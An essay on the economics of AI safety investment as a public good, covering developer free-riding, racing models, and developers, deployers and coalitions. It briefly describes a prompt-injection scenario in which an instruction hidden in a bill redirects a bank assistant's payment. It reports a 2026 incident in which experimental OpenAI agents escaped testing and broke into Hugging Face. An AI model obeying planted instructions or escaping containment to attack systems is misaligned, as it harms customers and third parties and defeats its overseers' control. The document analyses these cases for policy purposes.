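# Upstream AI safety investment as a public good: free-riding, downstream adaptation and stable coalitions

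## Developers, deployers and the basic contribution game

Upstream AI safety investment is the money and effort that companies training general-purpose AI models spend on making those models less likely to cause harm, before anyone builds a product on them. Only a few companies train the most capable models. Many more, such as banks and online platforms, rent access to a model and build services on it. When a developer makes its model safer, the benefit can reach every business that uses the model, their customers, and people who never touch the product. It can also reach rival developers, who may all suffer if an accident turns the public against AI. Only the developer that did the work pays for it. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone like this a public good, and they expect markets to supply too little of it because everyone who could pay has a reason to let others pay instead.

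Businesses that rent AI models can add their own safeguards, and developers can try to form a group whose members each do more than they would alone. Both possibilities change how much a developer has reason to spend on safety, but the free-riding problem exists even without them.

### A bank's assistant on a rented model

In March 2026 the British bank Starling launched an assistant in its mobile app that carries out banking tasks when a customer types or speaks a request. Its press release, *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), gives the example of a customer who needs £500 for a trip to Paris, asks how much to save each month and has the assistant set up the transfers. Starling built the assistant with Gemini, Google's family of models, running on Google's cloud, and did not train the underlying language model itself. In August the bank extended the service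 to all its business customers (*Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business*, 2026).

Google is the developer in this arrangement, the upstream company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. Starling is the deployer, the downstream company that builds a service on a model it did not train. One developer can supply competing deployers. EMARKETER's *Starling Bank launches a Gemini-powered virtual assistant* reports that Lloyds, a rival of Starling, also partnered with Google for its chatbot. Other developers sell to banks too. Itaú, in Brazil, built its customer assistant on OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), a seller's account of its own customer, the first phase covers about 300,000 people and the bank aims to reach all its customers by the end of 2026.

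Both companies in such a chain can reduce harm, at different points. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to pay a bill, and a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the bill to send the money somewhere else. The developer can train the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside documents, and can test it against thousands of such tricks before release. The bank can cap the size of transfers, ask the customer to confirm each new payee, watch for unusual payments and pass doubtful cases to staff. Each company's measures make the customer less likely to lose money, but better training protects the customers of every bank that uses the model, while a bank's transfer cap protects only its own customers.

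Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formally models this division with one provider and several competing firms. His example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety training by the provider benefits all the agencies, while further training by one agency benefits only that agency. Tsoy treats an agency's own data as more effective than the provider's because the agency can collect cases closer to its business. He limits the analysis to lower-impact errors like this one and excludes catastrophic risks.

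Neither company can easily take over the other's part, because each lacks knowledge that the other has. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that developers know their models' limitations and how they tend to fail, but not how people will eventually use them. A bank knows the use, and so what a failure would cost, but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. (Reed and colleagues call the bank the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model; Starling does both jobs.) Reed and colleagues give several reasons why this knowledge is not shared. Companies may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components from different companies interact, and so appear only once the service is running. *AI Safety Evaluations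 Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the same point from the technical side, that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

Privacy also limits what the developer can learn from deployment. Starling states that it keeps all data from the assistant within its own Google Cloud environment and out of training. That is a sensible promise to bank customers, but it means Google cannot use those conversations to train the next model to avoid the assistant's mistakes.

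Defects spread from one developer to many deployers in the same way as safety improvements. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a flaw in a single model update can pass down the supply chain and affect countless products, especially where the organisations involved communicate badly. A deployer's safeguards can catch some of these flaws, but each deployer has to catch them separately.

The letter s stands for one developer's upstream safety investment, S for the total across all developers, and x for a deployer's own safeguards, or downstream adaptation. The game below uses only s and S.

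### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares public goods with the other combinations of these properties, using examples from international affairs. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because it is rival and excludable. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are rival, but nobody can keep all the boats away. A satellite network is a club good because its owner can refuse access, but one more subscriber takes nothing from the rest. A stable climate is a public good because every country enjoys it, whether or not that country cut its emissions.

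Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing less than would be best for the group. A free-rider may still contribute something. For example, a developer with a respectable safety team is free-riding if it would spend much more on safety under an arrangement that all developers would prefer.

The current habit of describing AI safety as a public good goes back largely to a September 2024 meeting in Venice, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious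 use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the global reach of the danger makes it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Blomquist and colleagues note that a Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good had already come out that July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

The Venice signatories wrote mainly for governments. They asked states for emergency agreements, rules requiring developers to make a safety case before releasing the most capable models, and international research funds. The published versions differ on the size of those funds. In the copy in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, IDAIS asks for "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the text Gardels included in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in Noema magazine, sets a target of a third. Neither version defines a public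 good or explains which company would pay too little and why.

Blomquist and colleagues made that argument in a March 2025 report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures, they write, but cannot capture all of the benefit, and it knows it will benefit from other companies' safety work without paying for it. If many companies reason this way, total investment falls below what would be best for society. They base this conclusion on theory and on experience with climate change and pandemics, and do not measure how much any AI company underinvests. Not all safety work has both properties of a public good, but the pure case shows the incentive most clearly.

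### Five developers and one total

A game, in the economist's sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff that each receives for every combination of choices. Take five identical developers. Each chooses a level of safety investment s, without knowing what the others will choose and without any binding agreement between them. Each then receives

payoff = 6S − 15s²

where S is the sum of all five investments. The term 6S is the benefit, and it depends only on the total, so a developer gains as much from a rival's unit of safety as from its own. The term 15s² is the cost, which falls on the investing developer alone. Because s is squared, doubling the effort quadruples the cost, as one would expect if a company makes the cheap improvements first and turns to the expensive ones later. The numbers are invented to keep the sums simple, and do not estimate any real company's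 costs.

A developer acting alone weighs the benefit of a little more safety against its cost. Each extra unit of s adds one unit to S, which is worth 6 to the developer. The marginal cost of effort is 30s, the derivative of 15s². More effort is worthwhile at s = 0.1, where the marginal cost is 3, but at s = 0.3 it is 9, which exceeds the benefit. The developer therefore chooses s = 0.2, where 30s = 6.

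This is the developer's best response, the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The others' investments raise a developer's payoff but don't change the comparison between 6 and 30s, so its best response is always 0.2. The only Nash equilibrium therefore has all five developers investing 0.2. The total S is 1, and each developer receives 6 × 1 − 15 × 0.04 = 5.4.

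If the five developers choose together to maximize their combined payoff, a unit of safety from one of them is worth 6 to each, or 30 in all. The balance becomes 30s = 30, so each should invest s = 1. Total investment rises to 5, and each developer receives 6 × 5 − 15 = 15, nearly three times as much as before. A developer acting alone invests 0.2 instead of 1 because it counts only one fifth of the benefit that its work gives the group, and with ten developers it would count only a tenth.

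All five developers prefer 15 to 5.4, but the joint outcome is not stable on its own because each developer gains by contributing less. If one drops back to 0.2 while the other four stay at 1, the total falls from 5 to 4.2, and the defector receives 6 × 4.2 − 0.6 = 24.6. It loses 4.8 in benefits but saves 14.4 in costs, which leaves it 9.6 better off. The other four each lose 4.8 and end at 10.2. Their combined loss of 19.2 is twice the defector's gain, but it does not reduce the defector's payoff.

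In the table, every developer invests either 1 or 0.2. A developer that cuts its investment from 1 to 0.2 gains the same amount however many of the others stay at 1.

| Other developers investing 1 | Payoff from investing 1 | Payoff from investing 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −4.2 | 5.4 |

In every row the right-hand figure is larger by 9.6, so even a developer that trusts the other four completely gains by investing less. One that distrusts them also has to worry about ending in the bottom row, where a lone contributor loses money. All five prefer "all at 1" to "all at 0.2", but each chooses only its own s. Explaining the arithmetic to them would not help, and neither would an unenforceable promise, because the payoffs would stay the same. A fine of more than 9.6 for investing less than 1 would change them. So might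 an agreement that gives members a reason to stay in, which coalition theory studies.

Even the joint outcome is best only for the five developers, because the sum leaves out banks, their customers and the public. If a unit of safety were worth another 30 to these groups combined, the best level for society would be s = 2, and the five developers would still choose only half that level even if they agreed perfectly.

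### When efforts push against each other or pull together

Each unit of safety in this game is worth 6 however much other developers have done, so a developer has no reason to adjust when a rival does more or less. A developer's best response is always the value of a further unit divided by 30, so anything that changes that value changes the choice. Outside this simple case, a rival's safety work often changes it.

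Efforts are strategic substitutes if one party's best response is to do less when the other does more, and strategic complements if its best response is to do more. They can be substitutes when several developers pay for research into the same hazard and publish what they find. Once the others have found most of the problems, a further unit of research might be worth 3 to a developer instead of 6, and its best response falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Efforts can be complements when criminals look for whichever model will help them. One developer's refusals achieve little while a rival's model freely gives the same help, but they achieve more once the rival tightens its own refusals. If the rival's effort raises the value of a further unit from 6 to 9, the developer's best response rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

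If developers' safety efforts are substitutes, an increase by one is partly offset because the others do less. If they are complements, the others respond to an increase by doing more, and to a cut by doing less. The efforts of a developer and a deployer can also be substitutes or complements. A bank that caps every transfer has less to lose if a model follows a fraudster's hidden instruction, so it may be less willing to pay Google for a model that resists such instructions.

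## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Safety work ranges from a published paper to a decision to hold a model back, and only some of it meets the definition of a public good. Most of it is non-rival because it produces knowledge, or products that embody knowledge, and one bank's use of a safer model does not make the model less safe for another bank. Excludability is harder to judge, because a good also counts as non-excludable if shutting people out is possible but, in the words of *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), "prohibitively costly or impractical". Whether safety work is excludable can therefore change with the technology, the law and the owner's choices.

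### Six kinds of safety work

None of the work in the table is significantly rival, so whether it is a public good or a club good depends on whether the provider can exclude others from using it.

| Safety work | Can the provider shut others out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Not after publication | Public good |
| Safety tools released openly | Not after release | Public good |
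| Safety training inside a subscription model | Yes for users, no for people the model might harm | Club good for users, public good for others |
| Incident reports shared among a few companies | Yes | Club good |
| A delayed release | No | Public good |
| Avoiding a catastrophe that would hit everyone | No | Public good |

Once a developer publishes a method for making models ignore hidden instructions, its rivals can use the method without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies invest too little in ideas for this reason, and *Position* (2025) applies his argument to AI safety. It proposes requiring the leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their large models, so that outside researchers can work out safety methods on them and pass the results back. A company can keep a finding secret for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect most findings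 to spread eventually, because AI researchers have long posted papers and code openly.

The inputs to research, such as computing power, money and skilled people, are both rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. An engineer who spends the year on one company's safety team is not available to another. Open tools also need maintenance, and only a few institutions have the expertise to use them. Not every public good in AI safety is undersupplied, however. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, describes research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely.

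Safety training in an AI model sold by subscription resembles a satellite network, the usual example of a club good. Google can deny a bank access to Gemini, which also denies it the safety training. But if that training makes Gemini refuse to write letters for a fraudster, the people who would have received them benefit without subscribing, and Google cannot withhold that benefit.

A few companies that exchange incident reports can keep them private, which makes the reports a club good until someone publishes them. Excluding outsiders can also help hold the group together. It is harder to exclude others from the benefits of being able to respond to an accident. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparedness benefits many parties, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, narrow what they deploy or pay for standby capacity.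 He proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for responding to given emergency scenarios. The library of scenarios could be open to nearly everyone and the plans restricted to the parties involved, which would make the register partly a public good and partly a club good.

Delaying a model's release gives banks, governments and rival companies more time to prepare for what the model can do. The developer can't sell this time, because everyone gets it whether or not they pay. The benefit lasts only until someone else releases a model with the same capabilities.

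Avoiding a worldwide catastrophe is the purest public good in AI safety. It is comparable to Blomquist and colleagues' examples of disease eradication and a low risk of world war. They distinguish the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the tools for providing it. A developer can patent a testing method or keep it secret, but people everywhere will still benefit if the method prevents a disaster.

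### Safer products and safer bystanders

People arguing about whether the market will supply enough safety often treat two benefits as one. The first is fewer errors in the customer's product. A bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its customers' money, because each mistake brings complaints and refunds. The second is less harm to people outside the transaction, who don't pay for that benefit.

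Suppose a developer can add better error-checking to its model or better containment to its testing. Each would cost £10 million and prevent £40 million of harm. Without error-checking, £12 million of the harm would fall on customers and £28 million on outsiders. Customers will pay up to £12 million to avoid their share, so the developer can make a profit of up to £2 million, and the outsiders are protected without paying. Without containment, only £2 million of the harm would fall on customers and £38 million on outsiders. The developer would lose at least £8 million by adding containment, so it doesn't, even though containment would prevent just as much harm. We can therefore infer little about whether developers will invest in containment from evidence that customers reward reliable models.

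Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to third parties a non-product accident. He reads the economic literature as showing that market forces contribute much to preventing product accidents, though less where customers cannot see how safe a product is, or where companies must pay for the safety research before they sell anything. For non-product accidents, he finds that liability matters more. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for a larger role for insurers, but his distinction does not depend on that argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also holds that companies may have too little reason to reduce harm to third parties. One of its examples is AI-made intimate imagery, which causes victims psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

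Trout's example of a large non-product accident is a model still in testing that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. A related accident happened the following year, in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models running as agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident on 21 July. The company's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News, the agents gained access to five customer datasets at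 Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the break-in did not affect its customers' data or its commercial services. Those customers therefore had little reason to have paid for better containment. Hugging Face bore the cost. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) describes how the victim of such a break-in generally pays to repair its own systems.

Courts may still move part of that cost back to the developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly tested its technology without adequate safeguards (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) covers an earlier suit, which OpenAI called without merit. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for full records of what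 the models did and for $100 million in computing power (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). If developers come to expect such claims, containment will be worth more to them than the £2 million in the example. But Trout notes that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, where the public-good problem is also worst.

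### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

In the five-developer game, total safety was the sum of what everyone invested. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the sum with two other ways efforts can combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied all three to the reliability of computer systems, using the example of a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the combined work of all the builders (the sum) or on its height at the lowest point, where attackers will climb over (the weakest link). If the city has several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters (the best shot).

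If three developers put in 8, 5 and 2 units of effort, safety is 15 if it depends on the sum of their efforts, 2 if it depends on the lowest effort (the weakest link) and 8 if it depends on the highest (the best shot). If the developer who put in 2 units adds one more, the sum rises to 16 and the weakest link to 3, but the best shot stays at 8.

The incentives differ as well. Suppose each of the three can do a piece of safety work at a cost of 4. If all three do the work, each gets a benefit of 9, whichever form applies, for a net gain of 5. Under the sum, each piece of work adds 3 to everyone's benefit. Under the weakest link, nobody benefits unless all three do the work. Under the best shot, one piece of work gives everyone the full 9.

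| Form | If one skips and two work | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 for the one that skips, 2 for each of the others | Nobody works: 0 each |
| Weakest link | 0 for the one that skips, −4 for each of the others | All work: 5 each; or nobody works: 0 each |
| Best shot | 9 for the one that skips, 5 for each of the others | Exactly one works: 5 for that developer, 9 for each of the others |

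In the **sum** form, each developer's work adds to a shared total. Here a developer pays 4 for something worth 3 to itself and 9 to the group, so nobody does the work. Searching for ordinary faults and publishing them fits this form, since each finding adds to what everyone knows. So does protection against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because better containment at one company prevents that company's accidents whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues also place the joint development of safety standards in this category, and warn that without broad participation developers may move their work to places with lighter rules.

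Free-riding is more extreme in Varian's version of the sum because each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Suppose one developer would buy 10 units of safety on its own, and two others would buy 6 and 3. The first buys 10 and the others buy nothing, because they already have more safety than they would have bought themselves. In the five-developer game, every developer contributed something because its first units of effort cost little.

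In the **weakest-link** form, a developer that skips the work loses the whole benefit along with everyone else, so it cannot free-ride on the others' efforts. But a developer that expects another to skip will skip too and save its 4, so distrust can leave all three stuck at zero. Refusing to help criminals, the earlier example of strategic complements, fits this form. Blomquist and colleagues give another example, basic safety monitoring in every country where companies build or use AI. They compare it to watching for new diseases, which can start anywhere and cross borders.

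When reliability depends on the lowest effort, the developer with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all, because any effort above the lowest is wasted. The three developers that would buy 10, 6 and 3 units on their own therefore each buy at most 3. If costs vary, adding developers reduces reliability, since a larger group is more likely to include one for which care is very expensive. When reliability depends on the sum of efforts, adding developers improves it, since a larger group is also more likely to include one for which care is cheap.

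The right liability rule differs too. When safety depends on the sum of efforts, Varian finds that it is enough to make the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for the harm to everyone else. This fails when safety depends on the weakest link, because every party must then take care. If one developer had to compensate the others for every failure, the others would lose nothing from a failure and could stop taking care. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care. The same reasoning would support a minimum safety standard for all developers.

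Few real dangers are pure weakest-link cases. Suppose any of three developers could cause a catastrophe, and their independent chances of avoiding one this year are 99%, 99% and 80%. The chance that all three avoid one is about 78%. If the weakest developer improves from 80% to 90%, that chance rises to 88%. If one of the careful developers improves from 99% to 100%, it rises only to 79%. Extra care by any developer helps, but it helps far more when it comes from the weakest. Cornes (2007) studies such "weaker-link" cases and their "better-shot" counterparts, which lie between simple summation and the weakest-link and best-shot extremes.

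In the **best-shot** case, only one of the three developers needs to do the work, and each would prefer that another did it. If the work is worth 9 to each developer and costs 4, a developer gains even by doing it alone. But if they cannot agree on who will act and each leaves its choice to chance, in equilibrium each acts with a probability of one in three, and the chance that nobody acts is 8 in 27, or about 30%. If the work costs 12, no developer gains by doing it alone, though it is worth 27 to the three together.

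AI Impacts (2016) classed the technical problems of controlling very advanced AI as "single best effort" problems, a category in the economist Scott Barrett's taxonomy of global public goods. Barrett's example is defence against asteroids, where one country can protect the whole planet and may find it worth doing alone. AI Impacts concluded that somebody would probably make a substantial attempt at the technical problems if countries were not racing each other. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a candidate for this category, and recommend concentrating resources on such problems. But a discovery protects people only where developers use it. If one laboratory publishes a method, a rival that considers it too slow or expensive can leave it out, so adoption may still be a weakest-link problem.

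Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where people chose their contributions in sequence. As they had expected, people free-rode least under the weakest link and most under the best shot. They also noted that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. It is an open question whether the same holds for a company deciding how to spend a very large budget.

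Barrett's two other categories are coordination and mutual restraint. In coordination, everyone needs to do the same thing, such as use one format for incident reports, and nobody gains by deviating. In mutual restraint, everyone needs to refrain from something, such as nuclear testing. AI Impacts, writing about governments developing superintelligent AI, used restraint for the case where no country seizes the benefits for itself. Delayed release by companies is similar. One early release can end the benefit for everyone, as with a weakest link, but the company that releases early also gains sales. If those sales are worth 7 to it, and waiting with the others is worth 5, then all three companies waiting is no longer a stable outcome.

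### Objections to the label

The strongest practical objection is that safety work often makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Research on how to make a model do what its users intend also tends to make it more useful, and better tools for understanding a model's inner workings can help developers build a stronger one. Because a developer can earn money from such work, it has more reason to do it than the public-good theory predicts, but also more reason to keep the results secret. A government may also not want a rival state to have them. Sharing the results can increase the danger if it spreads capabilities faster than protection. Companies may also present ordinary product improvements as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing, so a developer's reported safety spending can overstate its contribution.

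In reply, Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety work that can be separated from capabilities from work that cannot. They put tools for detecting harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms in the first group, and alignment research, reliability improvements and evaluations that themselves require advanced AI in the second. Developers could share the separable work openly and pass some of the rest through trusted intermediaries who withhold the sensitive details. They add, correctly, that keeping a tool secret does not make safety itself any more excludable. But they concede a good deal, because the case for open sharing is strong only for the separable work, which does not include alignment research, the work many people would name first as AI safety.

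Another objection is that "AI safety" covers unlike things, and Blomquist and colleagues' comparison of international statements supports it. The Venice scientists treat technical safety measures as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration, another 2024 statement, names scientific knowledge instead, the Shanghai report names the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body names all three plus the infrastructure for development. Blomquist and colleagues answer that there are connected technical, scientific and institutional layers, and that no single description covers them all. An economic claim has to be about a particular activity, such as "published testing methods are a public good", because "AI safety is a public good" is too vague to test.

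Some critics worry that calling AI safety a public good could obscure who is responsible for it. The few companies that create most of the danger may look like participants in a common effort who have merely contributed too little. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the label could dilute the accountability of leading developers and states. OpenAI's response to the California suit is an example of such an argument. According to Khaleej Times, its spokesman said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

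The two ideas are compatible, however. Clean air is a public good, and a factory that pollutes it is still liable. Varian treats reliability as a public good throughout his paper but still assigns the fine to a particular party. Where a harm has a known source, as it did at Hugging Face, the public-good argument explains why the company had too little reason to prevent it but does not excuse the failure. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, as aviation and nuclear safety did, because existing authorities can then hold particular companies to account. They consider international agreements a waste of effort for safety measures that a single organisation can carry out effectively alone.

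They also warn that companies may invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to give them away, and that poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their development, as many did with limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that did most to cause the problem have more. A similar rule for AI would put most of the cost on the handful of developers and states at the frontier, but would not settle how they should divide it.

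## Free-riding among developers, and how it differs from racing

The few developers at the frontier compete for the same customers, which gives each another reason to spend less on safety. A developer free-rides when it cuts safety work because it benefits from the work of others whether or not it does its own. It races when it cuts safety work to avoid falling behind, for example because a longer round of testing would let a rival release first. People call both a "race to the bottom", and a company may do both, but a developer might free-ride even if it could never lose a customer to a rival, or race even if it got no benefit from its rivals' safety.

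### A racing penalty in the five-developer game

In the five-developer game, each developer gained 6 from every unit of safety, whoever provided it, and invested 0.2 when 1 would have been best for the group. This was pure free-riding, because a careful developer lost nothing to its rivals. Suppose each unit of its own safety also costs a developer 3 in lost sales, which its four rivals pick up equally, 0.75 each. Another unit of safety is now worth 6 − 3 = 3 to the developer. Solving 30s = 3 gives an investment of s = 0.1, half as much as before.

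All five developers make the same choice, so total safety falls from 1 to 0.5. Each loses 0.3 in sales from its own caution and gains 0.3 from the caution of the other four, so the two cancel. Its payoff is 6 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.01 = 2.85, down from 5.4. Sales that move between developers do not change the group's total payoff, so the best joint choice is still 1 per developer.

Racing makes developers invest too little in safety even when safety is not a public good. If a unit of safety were worth 6 to the developer that paid for it and nothing to anyone else, 0.2 would also be the right amount for the group, and the same racing penalty would still halve it. With a penalty of 6 or more, no developer would invest.

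### Remedies that fix only one of the problems

A government could correct the free-riding by paying each developer 24 per unit of safety, the unit's value to the other four. Without racing, the developer would then weigh a marginal benefit of 30 against a marginal cost of 30s and invest 1. With racing, the marginal benefit would be 27 and the developer would invest 0.9. A common release date, or any other agreement that stops careful developers from losing sales, would remove the racing penalty but not the free-riding. Each developer would still count only a fifth of the benefit, so its investment would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2.

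Free-riding looks like the much larger problem in these numbers, because the racing penalty is small compared with the shared benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a different balance. In its model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable, and faster progress adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which corresponds to free-riding. Each also improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving earlier, which is racing. The table compares Gan's results with those of the five-developer game.

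| | Safety investment per developer, five-developer game | Probability of catastrophe, Gan's main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding and racing | 0.1 | 75% |
| Free-riding only | 0.2 | 12% |
| Racing only | 0.9 | 33% |
| Neither | 1 | 6% |

Ending the race alone removes 63 percentage points of risk in this scenario, and ending the free-riding alone removes 42. Ending both removes only 69, because each problem makes the other worse. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger will speed up for a smaller prize. A racing developer here accepts one more month of delay only for a reduction in danger 33 times as large as the group would need.

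The percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that the racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research. The large role of racing therefore partly reflects his assumptions.

Gan's model still shows how developers can keep racing under a safety rule. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop. If a rule raised every developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, developers in the model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety work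 and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4%. The model probably exaggerates the developers' response, because they earn nothing from serving customers in it and so lose nothing by shifting computing power from customers to research.

In theory, both problems would end if every developer published its capability discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and because each developer's research would advance everyone's models, each developer would take into account all the danger its research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

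### Developers of unequal size

Real developers differ in how much they stand to lose. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described what he called the exploitation of the great by the small. He argued that the group member with the most to gain from a public good tends to bear a disproportionate share of its cost, while smaller members free-ride.

Suppose that, in the five-developer game without the racing penalty, a unit of safety is worth 18 to one large developer and 3 to each of four small ones, so it is still worth 30 to the group. The large developer invests 18/30 = 0.6, and each small one invests 0.1. The large developer gets 60% of the benefit but pays 90% of the cost (5.4 of 6). Each small developer pays 0.15 for a benefit worth 3.

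Total safety is 1, as it was with five equal developers, but it costs twice as much because the large developer makes expensive improvements while the small developers leave cheaper improvements undone. The large developer also still does too little, since the group would do best if every developer contributed 1.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian studied contributors who divide a fixed income between a public good and their own spending. They showed in 1986 that moving a small sum from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, because the one that loses the money gives that much less and the one that receives it gives that much more. Only transfers large enough to change who contributes affect the total. If this carries over to AI developers, using a modest levy on a large developer to fund a grant to a smaller one would add nothing to total safety,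 as long as both were already contributing voluntarily.

Size has a less certain effect on racing, because the largest developer has the most to lose from an accident but may also lose the most sales by being careful. A developer that is well ahead in capability, however, can slow down and still finish first.

### Races with a single winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and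 each loser receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster.

The only disadvantage of safety in this model is that it slows a team down, so a team would choose complete safety if it had no rivals. Competition limits the leader to as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead of the runner-up, and the enmity e is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing. It overtakes instead, because it can win with a safety level just under 0.4 and receive almost 0.4. If the leader chooses 0.25, the runner-up receives 0.15 by losing and would need a safety level below 0.15 to win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.25, which is its lead divided by the enmity,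 and the probability of disaster is 75%.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average probability of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about their position in the race. Their model leaves out money, repeated decisions and the possibility of sharing a market, but it shows that rational teams can run a risk that none of them wants.

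Bova and colleagues use the model to examine a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the teams promised half of these profits and valued donating them as highly as keeping them, enmity would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the leader's safety would double to 0.5. The effect is smaller if they care less about the causes. This remedy for racing has its own free-rider problem, since a less intense race also benefits developers that have not signed. The proposed solution is for the clause to take effect only once every competitor has joined.

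*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safer. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, safety takes more resources than speed. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to be disastrous.

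Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects a loss. Suppose that firms are equally likely to win, winning is worth 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10. With two firms, each expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. With five, each expects 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue expects −2, because it still suffers any catastrophe and can no longer win. So all five keep racing, though each would be better off if they all stopped. These invented figures hold the risk constant, whereas in the model it also rises with the number of firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that waiting does not protect a firm if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

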